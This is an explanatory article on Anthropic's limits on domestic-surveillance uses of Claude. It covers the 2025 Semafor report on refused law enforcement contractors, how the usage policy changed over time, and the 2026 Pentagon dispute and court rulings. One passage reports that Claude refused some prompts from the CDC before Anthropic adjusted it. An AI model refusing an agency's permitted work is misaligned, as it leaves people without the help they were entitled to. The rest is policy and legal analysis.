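# Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and its dispute with Trump officials in 2025

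## What was reported in September 2025

In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that Anthropic's rules prohibited, including surveillance of US citizens. Senior Trump administration officials resented the refusals and told Semafor they suspected a political motive.

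Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company launched Claude in March 2023, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a court filing from a later dispute with the Pentagon. Claude is a large language model, a system that is trained on massive datasets and can answer questions, sift large amounts of information and write computer code. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets rules on what people may do with its products. The version in force since November 2026 covers direct customers, customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorized reseller, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude. Anthropic may warn, limit or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation. A contractor that builds a tool for a federal agency on top of Claude is therefore also bound by the policy. A government exception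 is a contract term by which Anthropic loosens the policy for a particular government customer.

### How Claude reached federal agencies

Claude first became available to government agencies through Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) set aside for government work, and in a separate AWS marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. In the same announcement, it disclosed its government exceptions, which let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The policy's other restrictions stayed in place.

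Agencies could also get Claude through contractors. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a large government software supplier, announced that intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude on classified systems inside Palantir's data-analysis platform. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. It limited access to people working in classified environments, where agencies had already deployed the models (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified material, and Anthropic tuned it for intelligence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data.

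Two larger deals followed that summer. In July the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes. According to Anthropic, the department could spend up to $200 million under the agreement, though press accounts often call it "a $200 million contract." Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged for agencies in all three branches to get Claude. The terms GSA (2025) published were $1 per agency for up to a year, covering Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, which supports sensitive but unclassified work.

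By September, a federal office could get access to Claude through Amazon, a contractor such as Palantir, Claude Gov if it did classified work, or the GSA's one-dollar offer. None of these routes by itself permitted domestic surveillance, meaning the monitoring or tracking of people inside the United States by their own government.

### The Semafor report

Semafor published *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, by its technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2025), on Tuesday, September 16, during Anthropic's publicity tour of Washington, and updated it the next morning. Albergotti attributed the story's main claims to two senior officials who spoke anonymously.

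Albergotti did not say where the two officials worked. The headline attributes the irritation to the White House, while the text refers more loosely to hostility "inside the Trump administration." A day later, Benj Edwards (2025) retold the story for the technology site Ars Technica in *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*. Edwards called the two "senior White House officials," which is more than Albergotti's text supports.

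The officials mainly claimed that Anthropic had "recently" declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because it would not make an exception for some tasks. The only task they identified was surveillance of US citizens. By their account, the requests came from the contractors rather than the agencies themselves, and the contractors knew they needed Anthropic's permission.

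The officials also had complaints about the company's conduct:

- They worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively, on the basis of politics.
- They worried that it used vague terms so that it could read its own rules broadly.
- One of them said that Anthropic's position amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.
- They said that in some cases contractors had no comparable model to turn to, because Claude was the only top-tier one cleared for top-secret work.

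Other statements in the article are Semafor's own. Albergotti wrote, without attribution, that Anthropic limits how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can use its models because those agencies conduct surveillance. Albergotti also wrote that the policy does not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, and that rival companies' rules give more specific examples and often include exceptions for the police. Albergotti cited OpenAI, which bans only "unauthorized" monitoring.

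Edwards blurred this distinction in Ars Technica. In that article, the two officials say that contractors working with agencies like the FBI and the Secret Service ran into trouble when they tried to use Claude for surveillance. In Semafor's article, the officials describe refused contractors without saying which agencies they served, and the article mentions the three agencies afterward to illustrate how the policy works. It is reasonable to guess that some of the refused contractors worked for one of the three, but nobody in Semafor's article says so.

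In Semafor's updated story, the sentence about moral judgment describes Anthropic's position as one "which has long been in effect." A copy of the story on a privacy forum, in a thread titled *Anthropic refused US federal law enforcement requests to use its AI models*, has the same sentence without that clause. Semafor probably added it in the update, so it may be the editor's correction rather than a concession by the official. The clause matters because a rule that existed before the administration took office is harder to present as a reaction to it.

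In an opinion section at the end of the article, labeled "Reed's view," Albergotti asked how much control a software company should have over a product once a government agency has bought it. Albergotti predicted that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business, but thought the quality of its models protected it for now.

### GovCloud and top-secret work

The complaint that contractors had no alternative to Claude rests on a technical claim, and Semafor's version of it is somewhat misleading. Albergotti wrote that Claude was "available through Amazon Web Services GovCloud system" and, in the same sentence, that officials said it was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret situations. A reader would wrongly conclude that GovCloud is a top-secret system. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*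 also paired the two claims.

GovCloud is for unclassified data. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level," and AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* puts GovCloud at levels 2, 4 and 5, which range from public information to controlled information that is sensitive but unclassified. Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret, which Amazon handles in a separate system, the AWS Secret Region. Top-secret work is done in the AWS Top Secret cloud, which has its own accreditation and is physically cut off from other networks.

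Claude's approvals in GovCloud match this. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* announced that Claude was authorized there at levels 4 and 5 and at "FedRAMP High," the strictest tier of the government's security program for unclassified cloud services. The intelligence marketplace that Anthropic listed separately in 2024 is the one that leads to classified systems. This software catalog serves both the Secret and the Top Secret regions, according to *Buying and Selling Software and Services for the Classified Cloud Environment* by Carahsoft, a company that resells software to government. Writing for Amazon in *AWS Marketplace now available in the AWS Secret Region*, Bryana Tucci explained that Amazon tests every product in the Secret Region before listing it there.

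So the officials may well have been right that Claude was available for top-secret work, with the article attaching the wrong Amazon product to the claim. Albergotti's later reporting points that way. In February 2026 Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, gave the routes to classified use as Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's platform, and left GovCloud out. (Palantir's system, as the two companies described it in 2024, was at level 6, so it went up to Secret.)

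The mix-up affects how far the contractors could claim to have no substitute for Claude. A company handling ordinary case files for a law enforcement agency would have had good reason to work in GovCloud, which AWS says also meets the federal security rules for criminal justice data. Amazon announced the same approvals for Meta's Llama models alongside Claude's, so a contractor doing unclassified work had at least one other approved model in the same cloud, though officials may not have considered it "top-tier". The claim that there was no substitute is much stronger for top-secret work, and some federal law enforcement does happen at that level. When the Secret Region opened, AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017) listed the FBI among the intelligence community members that the older Top Secret region served. It is not known whether any of the refused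 contractors were doing top-secret work.

### What Anthropic told the press

Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor but did speak to the technology site Gizmodo, whose article *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* included remarks from a company representative and an unnamed source "familiar with the matter."

The representative said that Anthropic had built Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community and that Claude was available for use across that community. Since the FBI is part of it, this suggests that the bureau could use Claude for some things, and that Anthropic's limits applied to particular tasks rather than to the FBI as a customer. The unnamed source said that agencies were using Claude for national security purposes, including cybersecurity, but that the usage policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance.

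Neither of them confirmed or denied that Anthropic had turned contractors away. The source confirmed only the restriction, which was already in the published policy.

The representative also told Gizmodo that Claude Gov had received FedRAMP High authorization. That is odd, because FedRAMP High covers unclassified work and Anthropic had restricted Claude Gov to people in classified environments. In its announcement a month earlier, GSA had linked FedRAMP High to Claude for Government, the product in the $1 offer. Either the representative or Gizmodo may have confused the two similar names.

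### What never became public

No account names the contractors or gives their number, and Semafor dated the refusals only as "recent." Nobody has published a request or Anthropic's reply, so it is impossible to tell whether a contractor wanted to follow a single suspect under a warrant, search bulk data on many people, or do something the policy only arguably prohibited. Without these details, the charge of selective enforcement is also hard to test, because that would require identifying a comparable customer whom Anthropic had treated differently.

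Later sources have not filled these gaps. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025), Anthropic's chief executive responded to what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions. He cited the Defense Department agreement, the $1 offer and the work with Palantir as evidence of cooperation with the administration, but did not mention the surveillance requests. A January 2026 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Artificial Intelligence Goes to War*, repeated that the ban on domestic surveillance limited how ICE and the FBI could deploy Claude, but again gave no specific case.

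By February 2026, Anthropic was in a larger dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Reporters tracing the dispute's origins returned to the September story but added nothing to it. Albergotti retold it in one sentence that month, with no new names or dates, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still credited Semafor for it later in the month.

In March 2026, Anthropic sued the government over the Pentagon dispute. Its complaint includes a history of the company's federal work from 2023 to the fall of 2025, which covers the Palantir partnership, Claude Gov and the exception for foreign intelligence, but not the law enforcement contractors. Anthropic wrote in the complaint that, before the dispute, it "had only ever received positive feedback about Claude's capabilities from its government customers." The officials who complained in September might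 not have disagreed, since they objected to Anthropic's rules rather than Claude's capabilities.

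## What Anthropic's rules prohibited

Four versions of Anthropic's rules bear on the dispute, and they took effect in September 2023, June 2024, September 2025 and November 2026. All four prohibit tracking people without their consent. They differ mainly in how they treat other police work. The first two banned nearly all of it, with listed exceptions, while the later two ban particular activities.

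### The 2023 and 2024 rules

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using Claude for "any law enforcement application," with two exceptions for US law enforcement organizations. They could use it for back-office work such as call center support, document summarization and accounting. They could also use it to analyze data, either to find missing persons or for unspecified "other applications" that did not impair anyone's liberty or rights.

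Two more clauses in the 2023 text dealt with surveillance directly. One prohibited everyone from tracking a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without consent. The other prohibited businesses from gathering information on a person or group in order to track or target them. Its examples included facial recognition and predictive policing (using data to forecast crimes or who will commit them).

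In June 2024 Anthropic moved these rules into a single section that applied to all users. The ban now covered "any official local, state or national law enforcement application." Anthropic added internal training to the back-office exception and changed "other applications" to "other related applications," which tied those applications to the search for missing persons. It also dropped the clause about gathering information and replaced "behavior" with "emotional state" in the tracking clause. The text became less explicit about compiling records on someone, but this made little difference to the police, because the general ban covered everything outside the exceptions.

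The 2024 text probably applied to the requests that Semafor reported. Its replacement took effect on September 15, 2025, the same week as Semafor's story, and Anthropic had probably refused the contractors before then. If a contractor asked that summer to use Claude for police surveillance, both the tracking clause and the general ban prohibited it.

Some federal buyers may have stayed under the 2024 usage policy longer. Anthropic attached that policy to its *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft on a GSA contract. Under those terms, a new usage policy generally does not apply to an existing order unless the agency buys more services before the order ends.

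### Did the 2025 rewording change anything?

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), posted on August 15, announced the new wording a month before it took effect. Anthropic admitted that its list of law enforcement exceptions had "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted," and wrote that the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited."

The available evidence on surveillance supports this. The three clauses Gizmodo quoted from the new text, on criminal justice decisions, tracking and censorship, match the 2024 wording. The tracking clause still covered a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication."

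The claim is harder to accept for other police work. The section's heading had listed "Law Enforcement" among the prohibited purposes, but the new heading listed "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes," which implies that some law enforcement purposes were acceptable. For example, a detective might want Claude to translate a recorded interview. The 2024 text ruled this out, since it is hardly back-office work and has nothing to do with a missing person, but a policy that bans only certain police uses might allow it.

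Anthropic said it had already permitted "back-office and analytical use cases." But the only analysis mentioned in the 2024 text was the search for missing persons and related work. Anthropic may have applied the old rule more generously than it had written it, in which case the new wording described what it already allowed. To anyone relying on the published text, the rule would still have appeared looser than before.

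The August post also announced a help article about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* prohibits using them to monitor people's "online activities, behaviors, or movements" without notification or consent. It also prohibits compiling profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Anthropic therefore already read its rules as covering online activity, which the tracking clause did not mention.

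### What the 2026 text added

The 2025 version lasted just over a year. It was still posted in March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a record from a service that archives companies' terms. The service detected a replacement on October 9, and the copy it captured on October 21 gives the effective date as November 12, 2026.

The tracking clause in the new text is much longer. Anthropic now prohibits tracking a person or their property without the person's consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban covers real-time monitoring, ongoing monitoring, and "analysis of previously collected data."

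The last phrase is important because police agencies often already hold the data, such as phone records or license plate images. Under the old wording, a contractor could argue that the agency had done the tracking and Claude was only reading a database, but the new wording rules out that argument. Anthropic also added "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" to the clause's examples, next to facial recognition and predictive policing.

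Other parts of the section go further than the 2024 text did:

- The 2024 text prohibited using Claude to make criminal justice determinations and gave parole and sentencing as examples. The new one also prohibits *suggesting* decisions, and it names decisions to investigate, charge, arrest and prosecute.
- Users may not build or improve tools for the kinds of surveillance that the section prohibits. This matters to contractors, since many of them sell such tools.
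- Users may not compile dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them.

The section also explicitly allows tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymized analysis, and "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts," as long as nobody uses the work for a prohibited purpose. For example, a police lawyer could ask Claude whether past rulings support a certain kind of search, but a detective could not use it to decide whom to search.

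The text no longer includes the old permissions for back-office work and missing persons. This hardly affects most office tasks, because the new section doesn't prohibit accounting or staff training. It has more effect on searches for missing persons, since finding someone usually involves tracking them.

### Exceptions for government customers

The 2023 text had no exception for governments. Anthropic added one in June 2024, and the 2026 text repeats it word for word. It lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to limit the potential harm.

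An agency's legal powers count in its favor, but even an agency with a warrant would need Anthropic's agreement. The clause does not set out how to apply for an exception, what counts as an adequate safeguard, or how to appeal a refusal. It also refers only to governmental customers, so a private contractor might need the agency it works for to obtain the exception.

When Anthropic announced the exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis in 2024, it also gave combating human trafficking as an example of a permitted use. The restrictions it kept included those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Surveillance was not on that list, which makes sense because intelligence analysts routinely study people who have not consented. At first the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's system for rating how dangerous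 its models could be.

### Were the rules vague?

The phrase "domestic surveillance" does not appear in the 2023, 2024 or 2026 texts of Anthropic's policy, or in the heading and clauses that Gizmodo quoted from the 2025 text. Officials complained that the policy's terms were vague, and Albergotti added that it did not define "domestic surveillance." The Decoder put the phrase in quotation marks as if it came from the policy. Anthropic's tracking clauses do not distinguish between people inside and outside the United States.

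The phrase may come partly from the foreign intelligence exception. If an agency is allowed to analyze foreign intelligence, the surveillance it still can't do is mostly domestic. Anthropic later used similar language in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), where a company spokesperson described "mass domestic surveillance" as one of the "hard limits" at issue in a set of "Usage Policy questions." The word "mass" makes the restriction sound narrower than it is, since the policy also prohibits tracking a single person.

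The missing definition is therefore a weak example of vagueness. The 2024 surveillance rule was very broad, but it clearly barred police contractors from using Anthropic's models for surveillance. The officials had a better case that the exceptions were vague. It was hard to know what counted as a "related application" of a missing-person search, and Anthropic had conceded in August that users found the exceptions confusing. Nobody outside the company could predict when it would grant a government exception.

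#### OpenAI's wording

Albergotti took OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" to imply that police could monitor people if they had legal authority. OpenAI soon replaced that wording. Its *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, prohibited monitoring or profiling people's private information "without their authorization." Read literally, this requires permission from the person concerned, so a court order would not be enough. The policies also required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence uses, but that clause did not mention law enforcement.

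OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, extended the approval requirement to law enforcement. This is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's policy, which lets a police department do legal research without approval. OpenAI can also grant case-by-case exceptions to its other restrictions, but each exception applies only to the approved partner and use.

OpenAI appears more willing to approve investigations, though. Its principles for national security partnerships do not exclude them as a category. The principles prohibit "mass domestic surveillance" and explain the term, as Albergotti had wanted Anthropic to do. It covers a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within its jurisdiction, as well as inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage people, retaliating against them for exercising their rights, and fabricating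 evidence.

This is more informative than an undefined phrase, but OpenAI does not explain how much constraint is enough or how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass." It expects its decisions to form a kind of case law, but has committed only to sharing those precedents within the company. A contractor planning a product would have to ask OpenAI whether it was allowed, much as it would with Anthropic.

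#### How far the 2026 text answers the complaint

Anthropic's 2026 text addresses much of the complaint about surveillance. It specifies what counts as monitoring, including old data and police investigations. The officials might still dislike it, because the clearer wording rules out more of what they apparently wanted.

Some of the rules remain vague. Anthropic prohibits any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs the liberty" of a person, but every lawful arrest impairs someone's liberty, so Anthropic cannot mean this literally. "Legal research and analysis" could mean only reading case law, or it could include assessing the evidence against a suspect. The government exceptions also still depend on Anthropic's judgment.

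### Five cases

The following requests are invented, but they resemble work that federal agencies do. The table gives the most natural reading of the 2024 and 2026 texts for a customer without a government exception.

| Request | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize an FBI case file | Allowed | Probably allowed, depending on the purpose |
| Search data for a missing child | Allowed | Unclear |
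| Compile a named person's address history for an ICE contractor | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Scan public posts for threats to the president | Prohibited | Prohibited once it singles people out |
| Analyze foreign communications | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The 2024 policy listed document summarization as a permitted back-office use. The surveillance section of the current policy does not mention it, but a neutral summary of an FBI case file does not track anyone or suggest a decision. If the FBI asked Claude to include the most promising suspect or the best next step, the summary would suggest whom to investigate, which the policy prohibits. Anthropic would have to judge the cases in between, such as a summary that lists a suspect's movements in chronological order.

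Finding missing children was one of the few police uses that Anthropic expressly allowed in 2023 and 2024. Under the current text, such a search appears to count as tracking a person's location through previously collected data without their consent, and no exception covers it. A single search to find a child is arguably not "monitoring." Anthropic also said in August 2025 that it would keep supporting analytical uses it had already permitted, so it seems unlikely to enforce the clause here. But police no longer have written permission and would have to rely on Anthropic's goodwill or a government exception.

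All the versions of the rules seem to prohibit the address history work. The 2023 text prohibited gathering information on someone in order to track them. The general ban in the 2024 text applied because the task was neither back-office work nor a missing-person search. The 2026 text prohibits following someone's movements through old records and compiling a dossier in order to surveil them. The contractor would not be exempt just because each address came from a lawful source. This could change if ICE itself had a government exception that covered the work.

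**Threats to the president.** The 2024 text prohibited using Claude to search posts for threats, even if the posts were public, because this was a law enforcement application outside the exceptions. The current text is less clear about the search itself, since a program that only counted threats by region could qualify as aggregated analysis. But to protect the president, the Secret Service needs to know who wrote a threat. Once Claude picks out an account for agents to follow up, it is suggesting whom to investigate. If it then monitors that account, it is also tracking someone's online activity without consent. The published policy does not permit this, though Anthropic could permit it under a government exception.

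Agencies may not use Claude to analyze foreigners' communications by default, because the tracking clause protects foreigners as well as Americans. An agency covered by the foreign intelligence exception may do so if the analysis is legally authorized and stays within its contract. The hardest case is a foreign target who writes to someone in the United States. Anthropic's 2024 announcement did not address such messages, so whether an agency could analyze them would depend on its contract and how Anthropic read it.

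## Whether a supplier may limit lawful government uses

One of the officials who spoke to Semafor objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The argument behind this objection is that federal law authorizes agencies such as the FBI to investigate people, sometimes by watching them, and that elected officials and the courts decide how far those powers go. On this view, a supplier that refuses to help with lawful surveillance substitutes its own moral judgment for theirs.

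Trump officials made this argument more openly in 2026, when the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and wrote in a post that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed, reproduces the post in full.

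### The moral judgment objection

Lawful surveillance isn't necessarily acceptable, and its legality doesn't oblige a private company to take part. A data broker, for example, may lawfully refuse to sell location records to ICE even if ICE may lawfully buy them.

It can also be hard to tell what is lawful. The essay *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that a customer does not breach a "lawful purpose" clause by doing something only arguably illegal, and that national security has too little case law to make many practices clearly illegal. This argument is weaker for ordinary police work, where judges approve warrants and defendants can challenge the evidence. If the contractors in 2025 wanted Claude for investigations that a judge had approved, the officials had good grounds for calling the work lawful.

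Anthropic accepts that the government makes the decisions. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in the February 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that it was free to choose contractors who shared its vision. If Anthropic refuses a use, the agency keeps its legal powers and can buy another model or have its own staff do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

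The official was right that Anthropic had made a moral judgment. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. But agreeing to sell surveillance tools is a moral judgment too. Some of Anthropic's reasons were technical. In the negotiations, it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a risk that a supplier is well placed to recognize in its own product.

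The objection is stronger when a supplier decides case by case. A customer can read a fixed rule before buying and choose another supplier. If the supplier grants exceptions at its own discretion, as Anthropic's policy allows, it may end up judging individual government operations. A senior administration official told Axios in 2026 that there was a large gray area around Anthropic's limits and that negotiating individual uses would be unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander or detective could reasonably call it a veto if they had to phone a supplier for permission.

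### Is Claude like office software?

In the opinion section of the Semafor article, Albergotti contrasted Claude with Microsoft Office. Albergotti wrote that an agency can use Excel to track weapons or pencils without worrying about which, but an agency that pays for an AI model may find that the supplier prohibits some of its intended uses. Albergotti added that suppliers that "pick and choose" how customers use their software have generally been frowned on in government contracting.

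One reply is that a hosted model is a continuing service, and a supplier that stays involved has a better claim to set conditions than one that sold a copy of a spreadsheet program years ago. The supplier trains the model, replaces it with newer versions and may run safeguards while customers use it. According to Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used that version, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

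The reply works less well for Claude Gov, which resembles installed office software in some respects. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a classified system, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. The limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them.

Even so, customers depend on Anthropic for new versions. A federal appeals court later used this dependence against the company, reasoning that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the dependence also weakens the comparison with Office, because an agency that needs a better model every few months is asking its supplier to keep working for it.

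#### When there are few substitutes

A supplier's freedom to choose what it sells is easier to defend when customers can buy elsewhere. Officials told Semafor that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. In Fortune (2026), Michael recalled telling Hegseth that the Pentagon might be dependent on one software provider "without another alternative," which he called a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders.

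In that situation, a private company's refusal can stop a government project without changing the law. The contractor may have to wait for another supplier to get clearance, use a worse model or give up the work. This is the best practical argument against Anthropic's position in 2025. But Anthropic had published its limits on police work in 2023, so contractors could have learned of them before building on Claude.

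The shortage did not last at the Pentagon. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use," according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. This suggests that the government could find other suppliers within months once it made this a priority, though it does not show that the contractors in 2025 had a substitute.

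### The argument from purchased data

Anthropic gave its fullest public reasons for limiting domestic surveillance on February 26, 2026, in Amodei's statement on the Pentagon talks. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but wrote that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values." He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

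His example was that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* went further and called mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights.

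#### How agencies avoid the warrant requirement

The legal gap comes from the difference between demanding records and buying them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. The Court extended that reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

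Agencies argue that these rulings cover only records they compel a company to produce. They can therefore buy similar data from brokers, who get much of it from phone apps. Just Security gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

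Buying such data can give the government valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, as Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg. But a dataset large enough to include those people usually includes many others.

#### What AI changes

Agencies combined purchased records long before large language models existed. ICE, for example, used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial databases. These tools generally matched records by shared identifiers, such as a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories.

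Language models can work directly with unsorted reports, transcripts and social media posts. In some studies, models have identified anonymous people from the content and style of their writing. An analyst can also start with a trait instead of a suspect and ask, for example, who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE. Labor used to limit how many people an agency could study this way. With AI, a small team could profile a large population without any change in the law.

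The models also make mistakes. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Analysts may trust such answers too much, particularly if they fear blame for ignoring a warning, and an innocent person could end up on a watchlist.

This is a good reason to restrict the bulk analysis of purchased data, but a much weaker reason to ban tracking one suspect under a warrant, because a judge has already reviewed the facts and existing law largely addresses that kind of surveillance. Anthropic's policy prohibits both unless the agency has a government exception. If the 2025 requests involved individual suspects, Anthropic needed a different reason for refusing them, and Amodei's statement doesn't include one.

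#### Should Congress close the gap?

The obvious answer to Amodei is that Congress should change the law if it is out of date. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. As of July 2026, similar bills were still pending. A defender of the officials could say that buying this data remains legal because opponents of the practice have not won, and that a company should not use its contracts to impose the restrictions those opponents failed to get through Congress.

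Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) gives a more general reason to prefer legislation. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and the public has little say in their terms. A supplier can usually do little until the government has already used its product in a way it objects to. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, concludes that Congress and the courts should decide these questions. But she is equally critical of contracts that allow "any lawful use," because they leave the government to interpret its own limits.

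These are good reasons for Congress to act, but they don't show that a supplier must help in the meantime. The Senate's failure to vote is weak evidence that the country has chosen mass analysis of purchased records, especially since AI has changed what agencies can do with them. If Anthropic refuses, Congress is still free to decide either way. The main weakness of a refusal is that it protects people only from the use of Anthropic's models.

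### The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

The same question led to a much larger conflict with the Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. That fall, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services.

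According to the news site Zeale, Michael argued that the surveillance ban was unnecessary because mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and the Pentagon would never do it. But the Pentagon does not count buying commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, so his assurance did not cover Amodei's main example. The privacy group EPIC cites a New York Times report that the talks collapsed over this point. According to the Times, the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

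On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, and Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

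Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company accepted "any lawful use" and described its limits largely by citing existing law. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that nobody could "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tech Policy Press warned that this might not cover bulk purchases of data, because the government treats the Americans in that data as incidental.

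#### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026. She struck down the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary," and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

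The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under a 2018 procurement law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2-1.

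The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the judges thought Anthropic's control over Claude's training created such a risk. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not aimed the law at "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," and that any replacement for Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

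Neither court denied that a supplier may refuse to sell for certain uses. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. The courts disagreed over what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier can keep its limits, but the Pentagon may respond by removing the supplier's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

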